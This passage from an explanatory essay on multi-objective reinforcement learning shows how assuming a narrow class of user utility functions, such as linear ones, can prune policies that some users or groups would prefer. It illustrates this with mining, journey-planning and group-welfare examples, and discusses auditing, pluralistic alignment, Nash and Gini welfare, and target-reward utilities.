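The advice to learn a large set may be impractical to follow, as with the delivery agent, whose million policies shrink to two under linear utility. Even a large set is guaranteed to cover only some class of utility functions. Röpke's own broad set, the distributional undominated set, served the two decision-makers in his case study well, but their utility functions fell outside the class it is guaranteed to cover.

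The rule protects users when the pruning follows from their own answers and at least one question could have revealed that the narrower class was wrong. If engineers reduce {A, B, C} to {A, C} before release to keep the app simple, the passenger is no better off than if they had never found B. The same is true if the planner prunes after asking her only about A and C. Keeping the pruned policies in storage is a sensible precaution, since they have already been trained.

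### Stating the class

When a large set is impractical, designers can at least state which users the small one is meant to serve. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coverage set for an explicit collection of utility functions, and apply the idea even to problems with a single reward. They write that the developer chooses what to optimise in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas with several policies "the final decision rests with the end-user".

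One of their examples is a mining company that can work as usual or gamble on exploration, at the risk of failing to deliver what it has promised to customers. The managers don't know how much a broken contract would damage the company's reputation, so the method learns a policy for each possible cost $h$:

$$u_h = d \cdot (\text{amount mined}) - c \cdot (p + h)$$

Here $d$ is the price per unit, $p$ is the contractual penalty, and $c$ is 1 if the company breaks the contract and 0 otherwise.

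The formula leaves $h$ to the managers but settles something else. Every breach costs the same, whether the company falls one tonne short or delivers nothing. Suppose the contract is for 100 tonnes, a tonne sells for 1 and the penalty is 10. The company has three plans, and the two risky ones each have two equally likely results:

| Plan | Tonnes mined | Average utility for a fixed $h$ | If reputation costs 1 per missing tonne |
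|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large gamble | 300 or 0 | $145 - h/2$ | 95 |
| Small gamble | 200 or 90 | $140 - h/2$ | **135** |

The large gamble beats the small one by 5 for any $h$, so the method returns only the large gamble and the usual work. Managers who think that customers forgive a small shortfall would much prefer the small gamble, but they never see it. They still make the final decision, though all they can choose is $h$.

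Writing the utility class down makes the choice easier to challenge. A manager who reads "we assume that all breaches do equal damage" can object without knowing any reinforcement learning. Similarly, the journey planner could display a note that its list suits passengers who would always give up the same amount of speed for a point of comfort. B would still be missing from the list, but a passenger who recognises that the note doesn't describe her would know to ask for more options.

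### Auditing with outside users

Designers can also estimate how much utility users could lose because of the chosen class by testing utility functions outside it. For each test function, they compare the best policy in the coverage set with the best one they can find by any means. They can train a policy directly for each of a few dozen test functions, so they don't need the full Pareto front.

The table below audits {A, C} in this way for passengers who take one fixed journey. In each row, $w$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column gives the largest drop, measured after converting each journey into one with equal speed and comfort that the passenger would like just as much, so that different formulas can be compared fairly.

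| Test users | Share who lose without B | Largest loss, in points on each objective |
|---|---|---|
| $w \times \text{speed} + (1 - w) \times \text{comfort}$ | 0% | 0 |
| $\text{speed}^{w} \times \text{comfort}^{1-w}$ | 20% | 0.84 |
| the smaller of $w \times \text{speed}$ and $(1 - w) \times \text{comfort}$ | 60% | 3 |

The first row is the kind of test researchers usually run, and it reveals no problem. The other two rows show that the omission could matter a lot, but not that it does, because nobody knows how many real passengers resemble either row. Designers can use an audit to find where they need evidence about users, and they could get that evidence by asking a few preference questions that include B.

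### Many people and many values

These choices matter more when a system acts for a whole population. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people want, and pluralistic alignment accounts for people wanting different things. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* recounts that Peter Vamplew and others argued in 2018 that treating alignment as a multi-objective problem could make it easier to build aligned agents. In 2022, Vamplew and different co-authors added that giving each aspect of alignment its own objective could produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward. The proposals that *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reviews make quite different assumptions about utility.

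Several methods for fine-tuning language models assume linear utility and combine scores for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness in a weighted sum. Another method trains a separate copy of a model for each objective and blends the copies' parameters in proportions the user chooses. This avoids learning a whole Pareto set for a very large model. But a mixture policy picks one of several models at random, which is different from blending their parameters, so the guarantee for mixture policies does not carry over. Users also cannot get behaviour that no blend produces.

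Other proposals treat each person's satisfaction as one objective and combine the objectives with a welfare function. One candidate is the generalised Gini function, which gives the most weight to the worst-off person. Another is Nash welfare, which multiplies the satisfactions and takes the root:

$$\mathrm{NSW}(\mathbf{v}) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i\Big)^{1/d}$$

Nash welfare is appealing because rescaling one person's scores never changes the ranking, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. With two people, it ranks options the same way as the passenger who multiplies scores, giving B a score of 4 and A and C 3.16 each. A designer who computes a CCS and then applies Nash welfare has therefore already discarded B, the option it ranks highest.

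The most ambitious proposal gives every person their own utility function $u_i$ over shared values and applies the Gini function to the resulting utilities. Here a CCS can fail even if every $u_i$ is linear. For example, two colleagues who must share a journey might have opposite priorities, with one weighting speed at 0.9 and comfort at 0.1 and the other doing the reverse.

| Journey | First colleague | Second colleague | Gini score, weight 0.8 on the worse-off |
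|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 1.9 | 3.34 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.00** |
| C | 1.9 | 9.1 | 3.34 |

Journey B is the best choice for the pair, although neither colleague would choose it when travelling alone. The designers correctly assumed that each user's utility is linear, but they computed the wrong set because the choice depends on the group's utility, which is not linear. A Pareto coverage set (PCS) would contain B, since the group's score rises whenever speed or comfort does.

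*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2024 that no known system did all this. It suggests building personal utility functions from the PRISM dataset, which records how people from varied backgrounds rate language models' answers and how important they consider qualities such as factuality and safety. Importance ratings are easy to turn into weights, but they reveal much less about whether someone's trade-offs between qualities change once an answer is safe enough. Designers who rely on these ratings may therefore end up assuming linear utility again.

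Learning a large coverage set is also hardest in this setting. Most algorithms work well only with two to four objectives, whereas a well-known theory of human values lists ten, and a system with one objective per person could have thousands. Approximating a ten-objective Pareto front to within a tenth of each objective's range could take up to 6.5 billion search steps, according to Röpke's bound.

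Even the PCS excludes some users whom safety researchers care about. An agent that pushes a reward as high as possible may do damage along the way if the reward doesn't quite match what people want. Vamplew and colleagues therefore consider a user who wants a total of $\omega$ and no more:

$$u_\omega = -\,\big|\,\omega - \text{total reward}\,\big|$$

A method that assumes increasing utility can exclude this user's best policy, as it can the passenger's when he or she has a target speed. The researchers propose learning policies for several values of $\omega$ so that people can see what each limit does before choosing one.

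*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes, without experiments, that the system watch the user instead of asking questions. The system starts with a default policy and switches to another from the learned set when it detects signs of displeasure in the user's face or voice. The policies stay fixed, and the proposal assumes that the set already represents the full scope of human preferences.

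If the set is {A, C}, the passenger who wants B will frown at A's discomfort, and the system will move her to C. She will then frown at C's slowness, and the system will move her back. Harland and colleagues suggest that such adjustments may be a sign that the designers forgot some objectives, but they could equally be a sign that the designers discarded a policy she would have preferred. A system that checks only for missing objectives could keep adding them while the passenger remains dissatisfied.
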